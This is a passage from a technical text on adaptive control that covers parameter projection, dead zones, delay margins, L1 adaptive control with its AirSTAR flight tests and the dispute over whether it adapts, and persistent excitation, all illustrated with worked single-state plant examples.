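The inner ball has radius M and the outer ball has radius M + ε. For the single-state plant, take M = 3 and a tolerance ε = 0.5, so that f = (θ̂² − 9)/3.25. At θ̂ = 3.25, f is about 0.48, and the estimate moves outward at about 52 per cent of full speed. Outward motion stops at θ̂ = 3.5, but inward motion is always at full speed.

With two parameters, the estimate can still move along the edge of the set. Suppose it is on the edge at (3.5, 0) and the original law gives a velocity of (1, 1). The first component points out of the set, so projection removes it and leaves (0, 1).

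If the adaptation gain Γ is a matrix, the designer has to include it in the projection, because multiplying by Γ afterwards can turn motion along the boundary into motion out of the set. For example, if Γ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it turns (0, 1) into (1, 2), which points out of the set. Lavretsky and colleagues give a modified operator that starts from Γy, which is (3, 3) here, and subtracts the multiple of Γ∇f that cancels the outward part, which gives (0, 1.5).

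### Two facts about projection

The first fact is that an estimate that starts in the outer set never leaves it. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇fᵀ(dθ̂/dt). When the original law pushes outward and f is positive, substituting the projected law gives

df/dt = (1 − f) ∇fᵀy.

This rate falls to zero as f reaches 1, and f does not rise when the original law would move the estimate inward or sideways, so f cannot exceed 1.

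This argument requires no assumptions about the plant. The signal y could come from a damaged aircraft, a delayed loop or a broken sensor, and the estimate would still stay in the outer set. In the earlier proofs, the bound on the estimate came from V, so it relied on the plant's equations being correct.

The second fact is that projection does not spoil the Lyapunov argument, provided that the true parameter lies in the inner set. In the original proof, the choice of adaptive law cancelled the terms in θ̃. With a scalar Γ, the projected law leaves behind

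θ̃ᵀ(Proj(θ̂, y) − y)/Γ.

This is zero unless projection is active, in which case it equals

−f (θ̃ᵀ∇f)(∇fᵀy) / (Γ‖∇f‖²).

Both f and ∇fᵀy are positive here, so only the sign of θ̃ᵀ∇f is in doubt. Since a convex function lies above its tangents,

f(θ) ≥ f(θ̂) − θ̃ᵀ∇f,

and therefore θ̃ᵀ∇f is at least f(θ̂) − f(θ). The first term is positive because the estimate is outside the inner set, and f(θ) is at most zero because the true parameter is inside it. So θ̃ᵀ∇f is positive, and the extra term in dV/dt is negative. In one dimension, this just means that an estimate above 3 is too high if the true value is at most 3, so slowing its rise cannot hurt.

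The true parameter has to be in the inner set, not just the outer one. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, state the result for any true parameter in the outer set, which is slightly too broad. For example, if θ is 3.4 and θ̂ is 3.2, the estimate needs to rise, but projection is already slowing it down, so the extra term is positive.

### The example with a correct bound

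Return to the plant with θ = 2, Γ = 10 and a constant disturbance of 0.5. Under the original law the estimate drifted upward without limit. With projection it passes 3 after about half a second, slows down and approaches 3.5. There the plant obeys

dx/dt = −2.5x + 0.5,

so x settles at 0.2. This is less than half the error that sigma-modification left with σ = 0.1, and the resting point tolerates a delay of up to about 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.27.

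Without a disturbance, projection leaves no permanent error. If x starts at 1 and θ̂ at 0, x still goes to zero, and θ̂ ends at about 3.48 instead of 4.32. In the runs that started at x = 0.1 and 0.2, θ̂ never reached 3, so projection would have changed nothing.

The resting error is better than with leakage, but the error that the engineer can prove in advance is worse. With |θ| at most 3 and |θ̂| at most 3.5, the parameter error can never exceed 6.5 in size. The Lyapunov calculation then gives

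dV/dt ≤ −V + 6.5²/20 + d²/2,

so the tracking error eventually comes within about 2.1, if the disturbance never exceeds 0.5. For the same range of θ, sigma-modification with σ = 0.1 has a proven limit of about 1.1. The projected law has nothing that pulls θ̃ towards zero inside the set, so the proof has to allow for the largest parameter error that the set permits.

Better knowledge of the parameter reduces this limit. If the engineer knows that θ is between 1 and 3, and centres the projection on 2 with the same tolerance, the parameter error is at most 2.5 and the proven limit falls to about 0.94.

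Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2012), in *Adaptive Systems with Closed–loop Reference Models*, prove a general version of this for plants without disturbances. With the known parameter bound as a formal assumption, they show that the tracking error converges exponentially to a region whose radius is proportional to the largest possible parameter error and inversely proportional to the square root of the adaptation gain. The known bound therefore limits how long the error takes to reach that region, whereas Barbalat's lemma showed only that the error eventually goes to zero.

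### The same example with a wrong bound

Now let the true θ be 5, and keep the same projection. The plant obeys

dx/dt = (4 − θ̂)x,

so the controller needs an estimate above 4 to stabilize it. Projection holds θ̂ at or below 3.5. Once the estimate gets there, dx/dt = 0.5x and x grows as e^(0.5t). A deviation of 0.01 reaches 1 after about nine seconds.

The first fact about projection still holds, since θ̂ never leaves the outer set. The second no longer applies, because the true parameter is outside the inner set. The plant diverges even though θ̂, the only adjustable parameter, stays within its limits.

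Under the original law, without projection, x climbs from 1 to about 1.6 and then goes to zero, while θ̂ starts at 0 and settles at about 9.1. Sigma-modification with σ = 0.1 would have left a permanent error of about 0.63, but the plant would not have diverged. The leak in sigma-modification only resists a large estimate, so a large enough error can overcome it, whereas projection keeps the estimate inside the set however large the error becomes.

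A wrong bound doesn't always make x diverge. If θ is 4.2, it lies outside even the outer set, but any estimate above 3.2 stabilizes the plant, and the law can reach such an estimate. In this example, x diverges only if θ exceeds 4.5. The second fact is sufficient for the proof but can be stricter than the plant requires.

An engineer also can't detect a wrong bound from θ̂ alone. The estimate rests at 3.5 both when θ is 2 and a disturbance is causing drift, and when θ is 5 and the plant is diverging, so only x distinguishes the two cases.

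### Choosing the set

The bounds usually come from what engineers already know about the plant. In the example, θ − 1 is the rate at which an uncontrolled deviation grows. If tests show that this rate never exceeds 2 per second, θ is at most 3. Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues (2017), in *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible*, derive bounds this way for a plant with two states. They assume known limits on its natural frequency and damping, work out the ideal controller parameters for every plant within those limits, and take the largest values as the bounds. After a change of coordinates that simplifies the proof, the two parameters are at most 1.07 and 1.22 in magnitude.

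These calculations describe the plants the engineer has considered. Damage to a wing can move the true parameter outside the set, and damage is one of the main reasons for using an adaptive controller. A cautious engineer might therefore choose a much wider set, but that also has drawbacks. The table shows them for the example with θ = 2, a tolerance of 0.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.5, which eventually drives the estimate to its outer limit.

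| Outer limit on θ̂ | x at rest | Longest delay the loop tolerates at that limit | Proven limit on \|e\| | Rate of change of u just after the disturbance reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 s | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 s | 6.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.08 s | 12.5 | 20 |

Widening the set reduces the resting error but makes everything else worse. The resting values in the last row assume no delay. With the earlier delay of 0.1 seconds, a limit of 20 is useless because the estimate passes the unstable value of 15.1 long before projection becomes active.

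The outer limit has to be high enough to stabilize the most unstable plant that might occur and low enough that the delays and lags the model leaves out don't destabilize the loop. A diagram in Hussain's slides contrasts projection with the drift that Rohrs found, and marks an inner limit of 1.7 and an outer limit of 16.7, just below the gain of 17 at which Rohrs's loop becomes unstable. If no limit satisfies both requirements, as with the maximum gain on the X-15-3, projection can't help, and the engineer needs a faster actuator or a different controller.

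### What projection alone guarantees under neglected dynamics

Projection bounds θ̂ regardless of how the plant behaves, which removes half of the circularity that neglected dynamics caused in the proof for leakage. In the example, the controller can never command more than 3.5 times the current x, so the effect of the neglected dynamics grows at most in proportion to the state.

Naik, Kumar and Ydstie (1992), in *Robust continuous-time adaptive control by parameter projection*, studied a gradient law with projection as the only modification for robustness. For a wide class of plants with stable zeros, they proved that every signal stays bounded under bounded disturbances if the neglected dynamics are small enough. Without disturbances or neglected dynamics, the tracking error goes to zero. According to their earlier conference version (1991), the signals eventually enter a region, and neither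 its size nor the amount of neglected dynamics the loop tolerates depends on where the signals started. Ioannou and Kokotovic's theorem for leakage covered only some starting points.

The phrase "projection alone" needs qualifying, because the abstract of Naik's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Robust adaptive control and filtering*, describes a law that uses both projection and normalization, which scales the update down when the signals are large. The journal paper evidently counts normalization as part of the ordinary gradient law. According to the thesis, tracking deteriorates continuously as disturbances and neglected dynamics grow, so a small imperfection does not cause a sudden loss of performance. For plants whose input acts directly on the first derivative of the output, Naik and Kumar (1991), in *A Robust Adaptive Controller for Continuous Time Systems*, found that the mean-square tracking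 error goes to zero in proportion to the neglected dynamics.

Matsutani and colleagues prove a similar result without normalization for plants whose full state the controller can measure. They treat the bounded estimate as a time-varying gain in an otherwise linear system. Their result holds when the outer limit on the estimate, multiplied by a measure of the neglected dynamics, stays below a threshold, so doubling the limit halves the neglected dynamics allowed. They argue that other modifications of the adaptive law could not have covered every starting state, because those modifications bound the estimate only together with the tracking error.

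Hussain uses the circle criterion, an older tool that gives conditions under which a linear system stays stable when connected to a gain that can vary in any way between two limits. Projection supplies the limits. The proof treats all but one of the adaptive gains this way and deals with the last one separately. The slides also compare three controllers in simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion. A fixed controller tolerated the actuator's lag but not a change in the aerodynamics combined with the loss of half the elevator's effectiveness. A classical adaptive controller tolerated the second problem but not the lag, and the controller with projection tolerated both.

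### Delay margins

A pure delay is harder to handle. Matsutani and colleagues approximate it with ordinary differential equations and apply their theorem to the approximation. They concede that the resulting condition essentially requires the plant to be stable without control, which excludes the single-state example. Hussain and colleagues removed this restriction in 2017 with a different kind of proof, in which they follow the estimate to the edge of the set and back.

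In the example, suppose the engineer knows only that |θ| is at most 3, and that x has reached 10. The adaptive law then moves θ̂ upward at 1,000 units per second. From anywhere in the inner set, the estimate reaches the upper edge within about 6 milliseconds, during which x can grow by only a few per cent. Every value of θ̂ between 3 and 3.5 stabilizes every plant with θ up to 3. The loop therefore behaves like a stable linear system with a delay, and if the delay is short enough, x cannot diverge while θ̂ stays in that range. When the command is not zero, the estimate can move back into the inner set, but only once the tracking error is small. If the error grows again, the cycle repeats.

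For this proof, the set must contain the true parameter, and the gains near the relevant edge must also stabilize every plant that the engineer considers possible. In the wrong-bound example they did not, because a gain of 3.5 was too small for θ = 5.

Hussain and colleagues derive a formula for a delay that the loop can tolerate from any starting state. For their two-state plant, which may be stable or unstable without control, they choose outer limits of 6 and 1.4 and obtain a margin of 4.78 milliseconds. In simulation, the error became unbounded only when the delay exceeded 245 milliseconds, about fifty times the proven margin. The error also became unbounded when they removed the projection. They describe the margin as quite conservative, and it is useful mainly because an engineer can compute it before running the controller. They say that earlier global results, except for a small class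 of plants, showed only that some margin existed.

The proven margin is the smaller of two quantities. The first grows with the tolerance ε and falls as the adaptation gain or the square of the command increases. The second falls as the set gets larger. Doubling the outer limit from 6 to 12 would reduce the proven margin to at most about 2.4 milliseconds. The margin of 4.78 milliseconds holds only for commands below about 31 in size, because a larger command makes the first quantity the smaller one.

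### Dead zones

A dead zone is another way to stop drift. The controller stops adapting whenever the tracking error is small enough for the disturbance alone to explain it. For the example, with a threshold η, a smooth version is

dθ̂/dt = 10|x|(|x| − η) if |x| > η, and zero otherwise.

The designer has to know a bound on the disturbance instead of a bound on the parameter. With η = 0.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.5, an estimate that starts at the correct value of 2 with x = 0.5 stays at 2. The error stays at 0.5, which is two and a half times the 0.2 that remained under projection.

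In *Projections or Dead-Zones*, Sanei and French compare the drawbacks of the two methods. Without a disturbance, projection still drives the error to zero, whereas a dead zone generally leaves an error no larger than the threshold. In the example, the dead zone leaves an error when the command r is not zero. If r = 1 and θ̂ = 3, the plant settles at x = 0.5 while the reference model settles at 1. This error of 0.5 equals the threshold, so adaptation stops and the error remains. Projection would let the estimate fall until the plant matched the model. Under projection, however, even a very small disturbance can prevent the error from going to zero, and the estimate may drift all the way to its limit.

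Sanei and French then compare each method's worst case over a range of plants, starting states and disturbances. Their measure adds the largest values of the state, the control input and the input's rate of change. They prove that the dead zone does better if the assumed bound on the parameter is loose enough. They assume that the plant has stable zeros, that its input acts directly on the output's first derivative, and that the controller is a simple one whose gain can only rise.

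The last column of the earlier table shows why. A constant disturbance lets the gain drift up to its limit, and x becomes very small, so the loop looks healthy. If the disturbance suddenly reverses, the controller multiplies the change by the full gain. With an outer limit of 100, the input in the example would start changing at 100 units per second, compared with 2 for the dead zone at θ̂ = 2. The worst case under projection grows without bound as the limit rises, but under the dead zone it does not depend on that limit.

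This comparison depends on counting the input's rate of change. An engineer who cared only about the resting error in the example would prefer a high limit. The theorem also doesn't establish how loose the bound has to be before the dead zone outperforms projection, and Sanei and French say they have other results in which projection does better.

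## L1 adaptive control: flight tests and a dispute over whether it adapts

Projection limits how large a parameter estimate can become, but not how fast it changes within those limits. In model reference adaptive control, a higher adaptation gain Γ speeds up these changes and tightens the proven bound on the tracking error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√Γ. But a high gain also makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

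Naira Hovakimyan and colleagues show that faster adaptation reduces the delay a control loop can tolerate, using the plant dx/dt = −x + u + σ, where the only unknown is a disturbance σ. The adaptive controller estimates σ by integrating the tracking error, which makes it a linear integral controller with gain Γ, so the ordinary tests for linear systems apply. The loop tolerates a delay of about 0.1 seconds with Γ = 10, but only about 0.001 seconds with Γ = 1,000. L1 adaptive control, which Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao set out in a 2010 book, is meant to adapt quickly without losing tolerance of delay.

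### Predictor, adaptive law and filter

The controller has three parts. The first is a state predictor, a copy of the plant that runs in the computer with θ̂ in place of θ. For the single-state plant without a disturbance, it is

dx̂/dt = −x̂ + u + θ̂x.

A reference model receives only the command, but the predictor also receives the control input u. Subtracting the plant's equation gives the prediction error, x̃ = x̂ − x:

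dx̃/dt = −x̃ + θ̃x.

The second part is the usual adaptive law with projection, except that the prediction error replaces the tracking error:

dθ̂/dt = Γ Proj(θ̂, −xx̃).

The usual Lyapunov function, with x̃ in place of e, never rises. Suppose that the predictor starts at the plant's measured state and the engineer knows that |θ| is at most θ_max = 3. The initial parameter error is then at most 6, and at all times

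|x̃| ≤ 2θ_max/√Γ.

With Γ = 10,000, the prediction error never exceeds 0.06. With the earlier gain of 10, the bound would be 1.9.

Since u cancels out of the error equation, this bound holds for any control input, and the designer can change the control law without invalidating the proof. The bound also holds for inputs that destabilize the plant, so it doesn't prove stability; x and x̂ could both grow without limit while staying within 0.06 of each other.

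The third part is a low-pass filter on the control signal. An ordinary adaptive controller applies r − θ̂x immediately, but the L1 controller applies

du/dt = ω(r − θ̂x − u).

The filter C(s) = ω/(s + ω) makes the input u follow slow changes in r − θ̂x and respond little to changes much faster than ω radians per second. When Γ is large, the predictor and the adaptive law can oscillate rapidly, but the filter keeps most of this oscillation from reaching the actuator. On the plant with the unknown disturbance, the tolerable delay approaches about 0.16 seconds as Γ grows if the filter has ω = 10, but shrinks to zero without the filter. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe this as decoupling adaptation from robustness.

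### The L1 norm and the stability condition

Because the filter delays and smooths the correction, the control would not fully cancel the unknown push θx even if θ̂ were exactly right. Hovakimyan and colleagues use the term "reference system" for the loop with the filter and a perfect estimate. Unlike the reference model, it includes the unknown push. The uncancelled part of the push moves x, which changes the push, and the loop is stable only if this effect dies out.

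To check this, they use the L1 norm, which gives the method its name. A system's impulse response g(t) is its output after a very short input pulse of unit area, and the L1 norm is the integral of |g(t)|. This norm is the system's peak-to-peak gain: if the input never exceeds 1 in size, the output never exceeds the norm. The output adds up past inputs weighted by g, so it is largest when each input has size 1 and the same sign as its weight. For dx/dt = −x + u, the impulse response is e⁻ᵗ and the norm is 1.

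In the example, the system that turns the push θx into its uncancelled effect on x is G(s) = s/((s + 1)(s + ω)). Its impulse response is

g(t) = (ωe^(−ωt) − e^(−t))/(ω − 1).

This starts at 1, crosses zero at t = (ln ω)/(ω − 1), and then approaches zero from below. The areas above and below the axis are equal because the filter eventually lets the control cancel a constant push completely. The norm is therefore twice the area above the axis, or 2ω^(−ω/(ω−1)).

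Let X be the largest value of |x| up to some time, and X₀ the largest value that the command and the starting state would cause without the push. The push never exceeds 3X, so

X ≤ X₀ + 3 × (norm of G) × X.

If three times the norm is less than 1, we can solve this for X and get a limit that does not depend on time. The stability condition is therefore

6ω^(−ω/(ω−1)) < 1.

At ω = 10 the left-hand side is about 0.46, and the condition holds for ω above about 3.7. For a constant θ, the reference system is stable whenever ω exceeds θ − 1, so any ω above 2 is enough for every constant value up to 3. The norm condition is stricter than that, but it also covers a θ that varies with time between −3 and 3.

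Making the filter very fast brings back the sensitivity to delay. The table shows the reference system for θ = 2, with a zero command and x starting at 1.

| Filter bandwidth ω | Norm times the bound of 3 | Largest gap between x and the reference model | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.27 s |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.14 s |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 s |

With the earlier delay of 0.1 seconds, ω must be below about 14. A designer who knows about the delay can therefore choose ω between 3.7 and 14 before running the controller.

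The real loop differs from the reference system because the estimate is imperfect, but the prediction error limits the difference. With ω = 10, θ = 2 and Γ = 10,000, x stays within about 0.08 of the reference system, even during the initial transient. Raising Γ reduces this distance but not the gap of 0.15 between the reference system and the reference model, because that gap depends on the filter.

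The general theorem also allows disturbances, an unknown input gain and time-varying parameters, if the engineer knows bounds on all of them and on how fast the parameters and disturbances change. In simulations of Rohrs's plant, the L1 controller kept every signal bounded under the command that had destabilized the standard law.

### The AirSTAR flights

NASA tested L1 adaptive control on AirSTAR, a facility for flying scale models in conditions too dangerous for a full-size airliner. The aircraft was a twin-turbine jet built at 5.5 per cent of full scale, with a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. A pilot flew it from a ground station, where the control computers also ran. Radio links and processing added about 22 milliseconds of delay. The main tests took place at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in June and September 2010.

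Hovakimyan and colleagues designed the controller from a linear model at a single flight condition, 80 knots and 1,000 feet. They chose second-order filters to give a delay margin of at least 0.125 seconds and a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, which would keep the loop stable if the actuators became up to twice as effective as expected. They kept the filters and adaptation settings the same throughout the main tests but changed the predictor to specify different behaviour at high speed and beyond the stall. A non-adaptive stabilizer for pitch and roll ran alongside the adaptive controller.

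The adaptive law also differed from the one above. Every 1/600 second, the flight computer chose a new estimate of the total disturbance to cancel the prediction error left over from the previous step. For the single-state predictor, this estimate would be about −600x̃, a fixed multiple of the latest prediction error. Because no estimate accumulates over time, none can drift, and the law needs no projection.

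To measure the delay margin, the team added delay until the aircraft became unstable or began to oscillate strongly. The controller tolerated an extra 0.125 seconds, for a total of 0.147 seconds. The team later made the pitch filter faster for more precise flying beyond the stall, and the margin fell to 0.117 seconds, as the theory predicts.

Another test reduced the aircraft's natural stability. Software moved two of the four elevator segments to push the nose further in the direction it was already moving, which left the pilot with half the usual pitch control. Spoilers on the wings reduced the roll damping at the same time. At 50 per cent degradation the pilot noticed no difference, and at 75 per cent roll control became slightly worse. At 100 per cent, where the aircraft has no natural stability left, the controller kept it stable, but the roll rate oscillated by up to 20 degrees per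 second. At 125 per cent, the June version of the controller could not compensate for the degradation.

The team also asked the pilot to hold the nose 18 degrees above the oncoming airflow, well past the stall, without banking more than 45 degrees. With the stick connected directly to the control surfaces, the pilot failed all three attempts, and the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. With the L1 controller, the pilot succeeded in both attempts, and the bank angle stayed within 15 degrees.

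In September the pilot flew difficult approaches to a virtual runway and rated them on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). For the undamaged aircraft, the rating was 4 without feedback and 3 with the L1 controller. At 100 per cent degradation, it was 10 without feedback and 5 with the controller. At 125 per cent, the pilot landed safely with the controller and gave a rating of 7.

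The controller worked well on a difficult aircraft, including far from its design condition, but these results don't show that adaptation was responsible. The comparison was with an aircraft that had no feedback, and a well-designed fixed controller would also have improved on that.

Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems*, describe a drawback that emerged in later flight tests. Normally, an aircraft responds less to the stick as it slows down, and pilots use this as a cue. The L1 controller kept the response the same, so the pilots had to spend more time watching their instruments. Snyder and his co-authors propose letting the desired response change during flight, and prove that the loop stays close to its new target if the changes are far enough apart. They tested this only in simulation. They also write that in earlier flights, including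 those of AirSTAR and a Learjet, engineers either did not schedule the controller or did so without rigorous analysis.

### A fixed controller that does the same job

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, argue that the filter makes the adaptation pointless. Their argument takes only a few lines on the single-state plant. With a zero command, the L1 control law is

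du/dt = −ω(u + θ̂x) = −ω(u + θx) − ωθ̃x.

The quantity u + θx contains the unknown θ, but according to the plant's equation it equals dx/dt + x. Therefore

du/dt = −ω(dx/dt + x) − ωθ̃x.

Without the last term, this integrates to

u = −ωx − ω∫x dt,

apart from a constant that depends on the starting values. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the most common kinds in industry, which responds to the error and to its accumulated total. Both of its gains equal ω, so an engineer can build it without knowing or estimating θ.

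The adaptation enters only through the last term, −ωθ̃x. Ortega and Panteley prove that if the L1 loop stays bounded, then θ̃x goes to zero and the controller converges to the PI controller, for any positive adaptation gain and any starting state. They also prove that if the PI controller does not stabilize the plant, the L1 controller cannot keep it bounded.

In the example, the PI controller stabilizes the plant with θ = 2 if ω is above 1, and every constant θ up to 3 if ω is above 2. With ω = 10, neither controller can handle θ = 12. In the ideal model, the original adaptive law could, because it has no filter and its gain can grow as large as needed. The controller it approximates, u = r − θx, does require knowledge of θ.

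The theorem covers plants with one input, a known input gain, a fully measured state and constant parameters. In a companion paper, *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?*, Ortega and Panteley (2014) show that the ideal L1 controller has a form that doesn't depend on the unknown parameters, for any filter whose output cannot jump when its input does. They say they cannot establish similar results in general when the controller measures only the plant's output. An adaptive controller can control some plants of that kind that no fixed linear controller can.

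The method's developers already knew about the fixed controller. In their 2011 article, Hovakimyan and colleagues rewrote the reference system's controller in a form with no unknown parameters, and for the example it is the same PI controller. They also give a version for an unknown input gain. The two theorems agree closely, but their authors draw opposite conclusions from them.

| | Hovakimyan and colleagues | Ortega and Panteley |
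|---|---|---|
| Result | The L1 loop stays within a distance of the reference system that shrinks as 1/√Γ | The L1 controller equals a PI controller plus a term that vanishes |
| Unknown parameters | May vary at a limited rate | Constant |
| Input gain | May be unknown within a known range | Known |
| Disturbances | Allowed, within known bounds | None |
| Condition | The norm condition holds, and the predictor starts at the plant's state | The loop stays bounded |

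For plants that both theorems cover, the fixed controller reproduces the reference system exactly, while the L1 controller only approximates it. Increasing the adaptation gain brings the L1 controller closer to one that doesn't adapt.

### Objections to tracking and robustness

Ortega and Panteley also refer to a longer critique by Petros Ioannou and others, including Annaswamy, Narendra and Ortega, which uses theory and simulations to examine the claims made for the method. The conference paper *What is L1 adaptive control* (2013) raises several similar objections.

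The filter removes the original law's guarantee that the tracking error goes to zero. In the example with ω = 10 and the command r = sin t, the reference system's output swings about 11 per cent further than the reference model's, and this error persists. But a constant command causes no permanent error.

Another objection is that the computer may update too slowly to follow the predictor and the adaptive law. These oscillate at about √Γ radians per second near x = 1, or 100 for Γ = 10,000, and ten times as fast near x = 10. Slow updates add numerical errors, which can make the estimate oscillate without converging. According to the conference paper, the developers mistook these numerical oscillations for a property of adaptive control and added the filter to hide them. A further objection in the paper is to comparisons with an ordinary adaptive controller whose gain is far higher than its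 designers would recommend.

The numerical objection doesn't explain why the tolerable delay fell to 0.001 seconds in the calculation at the start, which used exact equations. But that calculation assumes the engineer wants such a high gain. With Γ = 10, the ordinary controller tolerated a delay of 0.1 seconds without a filter.

The paper also says that the filter reduces robustness to neglected dynamics. Results from Hovakimyan and colleagues partly support this. On the plant with the unknown disturbance, the ordinary adaptive controller remains stable however much more effective the actuator becomes, and so does the fixed controller that the L1 controller approximates. The L1 controller's gain margin, in contrast, approaches 6 decibels, a factor of two, as Γ grows. For a first-order filter, this factor works out as (1 + ω)/ω, which is only 1.1 for ω = 10. The filter therefore makes the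 loop more tolerant of delay but less tolerant of an unexpectedly strong actuator. (Versions of the method that also estimate the input gain address this case.)

Ortega and Panteley also object that the bound on the transient requires the predictor to start exactly at the plant's state, which no sensor can measure perfectly. Hovakimyan and colleagues had already addressed this point. They show that, for constant parameters, a wrong starting state adds an error that decays exponentially. In the example, an initial measurement error of 0.1 raises the bound on the prediction error from 0.06 to about 0.12, which is still useful.

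### Hovakimyan's defence

Hovakimyan rejects the critics' conclusions. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, a page on her website, describes the method's main contribution as arbitrarily fast adaptation with a delay margin that stays above zero. With one set of design parameters and no retuning, an engineer can predict the controller's performance both during and after transients.

The page also responds to the comparison with PI control. For a plant with known parameters and an unknown disturbance, it derives the L1 controller from a PI controller by simultaneously feeding the prediction error to the integrator and adding a low-pass filter after the integrator. The integrator's gain determines the trade-off between performance and robustness in a standard PI controller, but the filter determines it in the L1 controller, so the integrator's gain can be as high as the computer permits. In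 Hovakimyan's view, this lets the controller compensate for rapidly changing uncertainty.

That is a fair comparison with a PI controller whose integrator gain is Γ, but it does not answer Ortega and Panteley, whose PI controller has gains of ω. Their controller produces the input that the filtered controller would produce if it knew θ perfectly at every moment, so faster adaptation can't improve on it. This remains true if θ changes quickly, because the step that replaces u + θx with dx/dt + x does not require θ to be constant.

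Another answer in *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* is stronger. The L1 controller does not have to invert the desired dynamics explicitly, as several kinds of fixed robust controller do, and according to the page this makes it suitable for a wider range of nonlinear plants. Inversion is easy in the example, since the PI controller needs only x and its integral, but the equivalence theorem may not apply to plants with nonlinearities or incomplete measurements. The page acknowledges, however, that with incomplete measurements the norm condition can be hard to verify and the performance bounds can be very conservative, and that the best choice of filter is an open question.

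In *Analysis of Linear L1 Adaptive Control Architectures for Aerospace Applications* (2012), Pettersson, Åström and colleagues from the aircraft manufacturer Saab and Lund University independently assessed the version with stepwise estimates, the type that flew on AirSTAR. They found that it is a linear controller with constant coefficients as long as no projection is active. So the AirSTAR controller was also linear between changes to its predictor, apart from limits on the actuators. It estimated a changing disturbance, but the rule that turned measurements into control inputs stayed the same.

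Pettersson and colleagues nevertheless considered the method a useful, structured way to design a good flight controller. On a model of a fighter jet, it rejected disturbances at the plant's input much better than a conventional controller with integral action, although it passed more measurement noise to the actuators. They also noted that its predictor can include actuator limits and other nonlinearities, which the equivalent linear form loses.

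Linearity may even be an advantage for certification. Hovakimyan and colleagues developed L1 theory partly to make adaptive flight controllers cheaper to certify, and existing procedures for airliners rely on the gain and phase margins of linear controllers. Engineers can calculate those margins directly for an L1 controller's fixed linear equivalent.

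## Persistent excitation and concurrent learning: when the true parameters are found

An L1 controller can fly an aircraft well without learning the aircraft's true coefficients, and under model reference adaptive control the tracking error can vanish while the parameter estimate is still wrong. A wrong estimate may be good enough for one command but fail on the next. True parameter values carry over to new commands, and *Composite Learning Control With Application* lists exponential stability and robustness to measurement noise among the other benefits of finding them. Whether a controller finds them depends mostly on the data it receives.

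### What the data can determine

Suppose the example plant has two unknown parameters:

dx/dt = −x + u + θ₁x + θ₂.

Here θ₁ is 2, as before, and θ₂ is a constant push of 0.5, which earlier examples treated as a disturbance. The regressor, the list of known signals that multiply the unknowns, is φ = (x, 1). The controller applies u = r − θ̂₁x − θ̂₂, and with Γ = 10 the standard adaptive law is

dθ̂₁/dt = −10xe and dθ̂₂/dt = −10e.

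While the command holds x at 1, the controller cancels the unknown push exactly whenever θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ = 2.5, so an estimate of (1.25, 1.25) works as well as the true (2, 0.5). If the loop starts there with no tracking error, the estimate never moves. But if the command later takes the plant to x = −1, the true push is −1.5, and the controller cancels none of it because the push computed from this estimate is zero.

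The matrix φφᵀ shows which combinations of parameters the data can determine. At x = 1 all four of its entries are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2, in the direction (1, 1), and 0, in the direction (1, −1). An error in the sum of the estimates therefore affects the plant, but raising one estimate and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect.

Persistent excitation requires this gap to close again and again. In the definition that Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Systems*, use, a bounded φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that

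∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every starting time t.

The inequality means that the smallest eigenvalue of the integral is at least α, so every combination of the parameters must be tested within any window of length T. If x stays at 1, the integral has a zero eigenvalue however long the window is. If x = sin t, the integral over a window of 2π is a diagonal matrix with entries π and 2π, so the condition holds with α = π.

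*A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning* (Chowdhary and Johnson) gives the usual rule of thumb that the signal needs as many spectral lines as there are unknown parameters. A constant signal has one line and a sine wave has two, so a constant command could determine only one of the two gains in Rohrs's example.

### What persistent excitation buys

Under persistent excitation, the standard law drives both the tracking error and the parameter error to zero exponentially, provided the other assumptions of the proof hold. Gaudio and colleagues note that persistent excitation is both necessary and sufficient for this convergence to be uniform in time.

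Exponential convergence also helps the loop tolerate some disturbances, because adaptation now pulls the parameter error back toward zero. In the original one-parameter plant with a zero command, a constant disturbance of 0.5 made θ̂ grow without limit. With a command of 1, x stays near 1, which is enough excitation for a single parameter. The same disturbance then moves θ̂ from 2 to 2.5, where it stops, and the tracking error goes to zero. The remaining error in the estimate is proportional to the disturbance.

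The tolerance can be very small, as Rohrs and colleagues warned, and convergence can be very slow. In the two-parameter example, suppose the command makes the reference model follow 1 + 0.1 sin t. This is persistently exciting, but α is only about 0.016, about 200 times smaller than for sin t. In the linearized, averaged loop, an error in the split between θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ takes about four hours to shrink by 63 per cent.

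Raising the adaptation gain makes this worse. With Γ = 0.5, the same reduction would take about 13 minutes. At Γ = 10, the law quickly adjusts the sum of the two estimates to cancel each swing in the tracking error, which leaves little error for learning each parameter separately.

### Probing and caution

This is one case of a general conflict between control and learning. A good regulator keeps the state nearly constant, which leaves little information for learning about the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to Feldbaum, who introduced dual control in 1960. An optimal input for an uncertain plant must probe the plant so that the controller learns, but also be cautious enough to keep the plant under control. Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding the right mix the grand goal of adaptive control, and compare it with exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

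In the example, suppose the engineer wants x at 1 and adds a test swing of 0.1 to learn the parameters. Doubling the swing to 0.2 cuts the learning time from four hours to one, but x then strays twice as far from 1. The swing also has to continue for as long as the controller relies on persistent excitation, so the plant may never do exactly what the engineer wanted.

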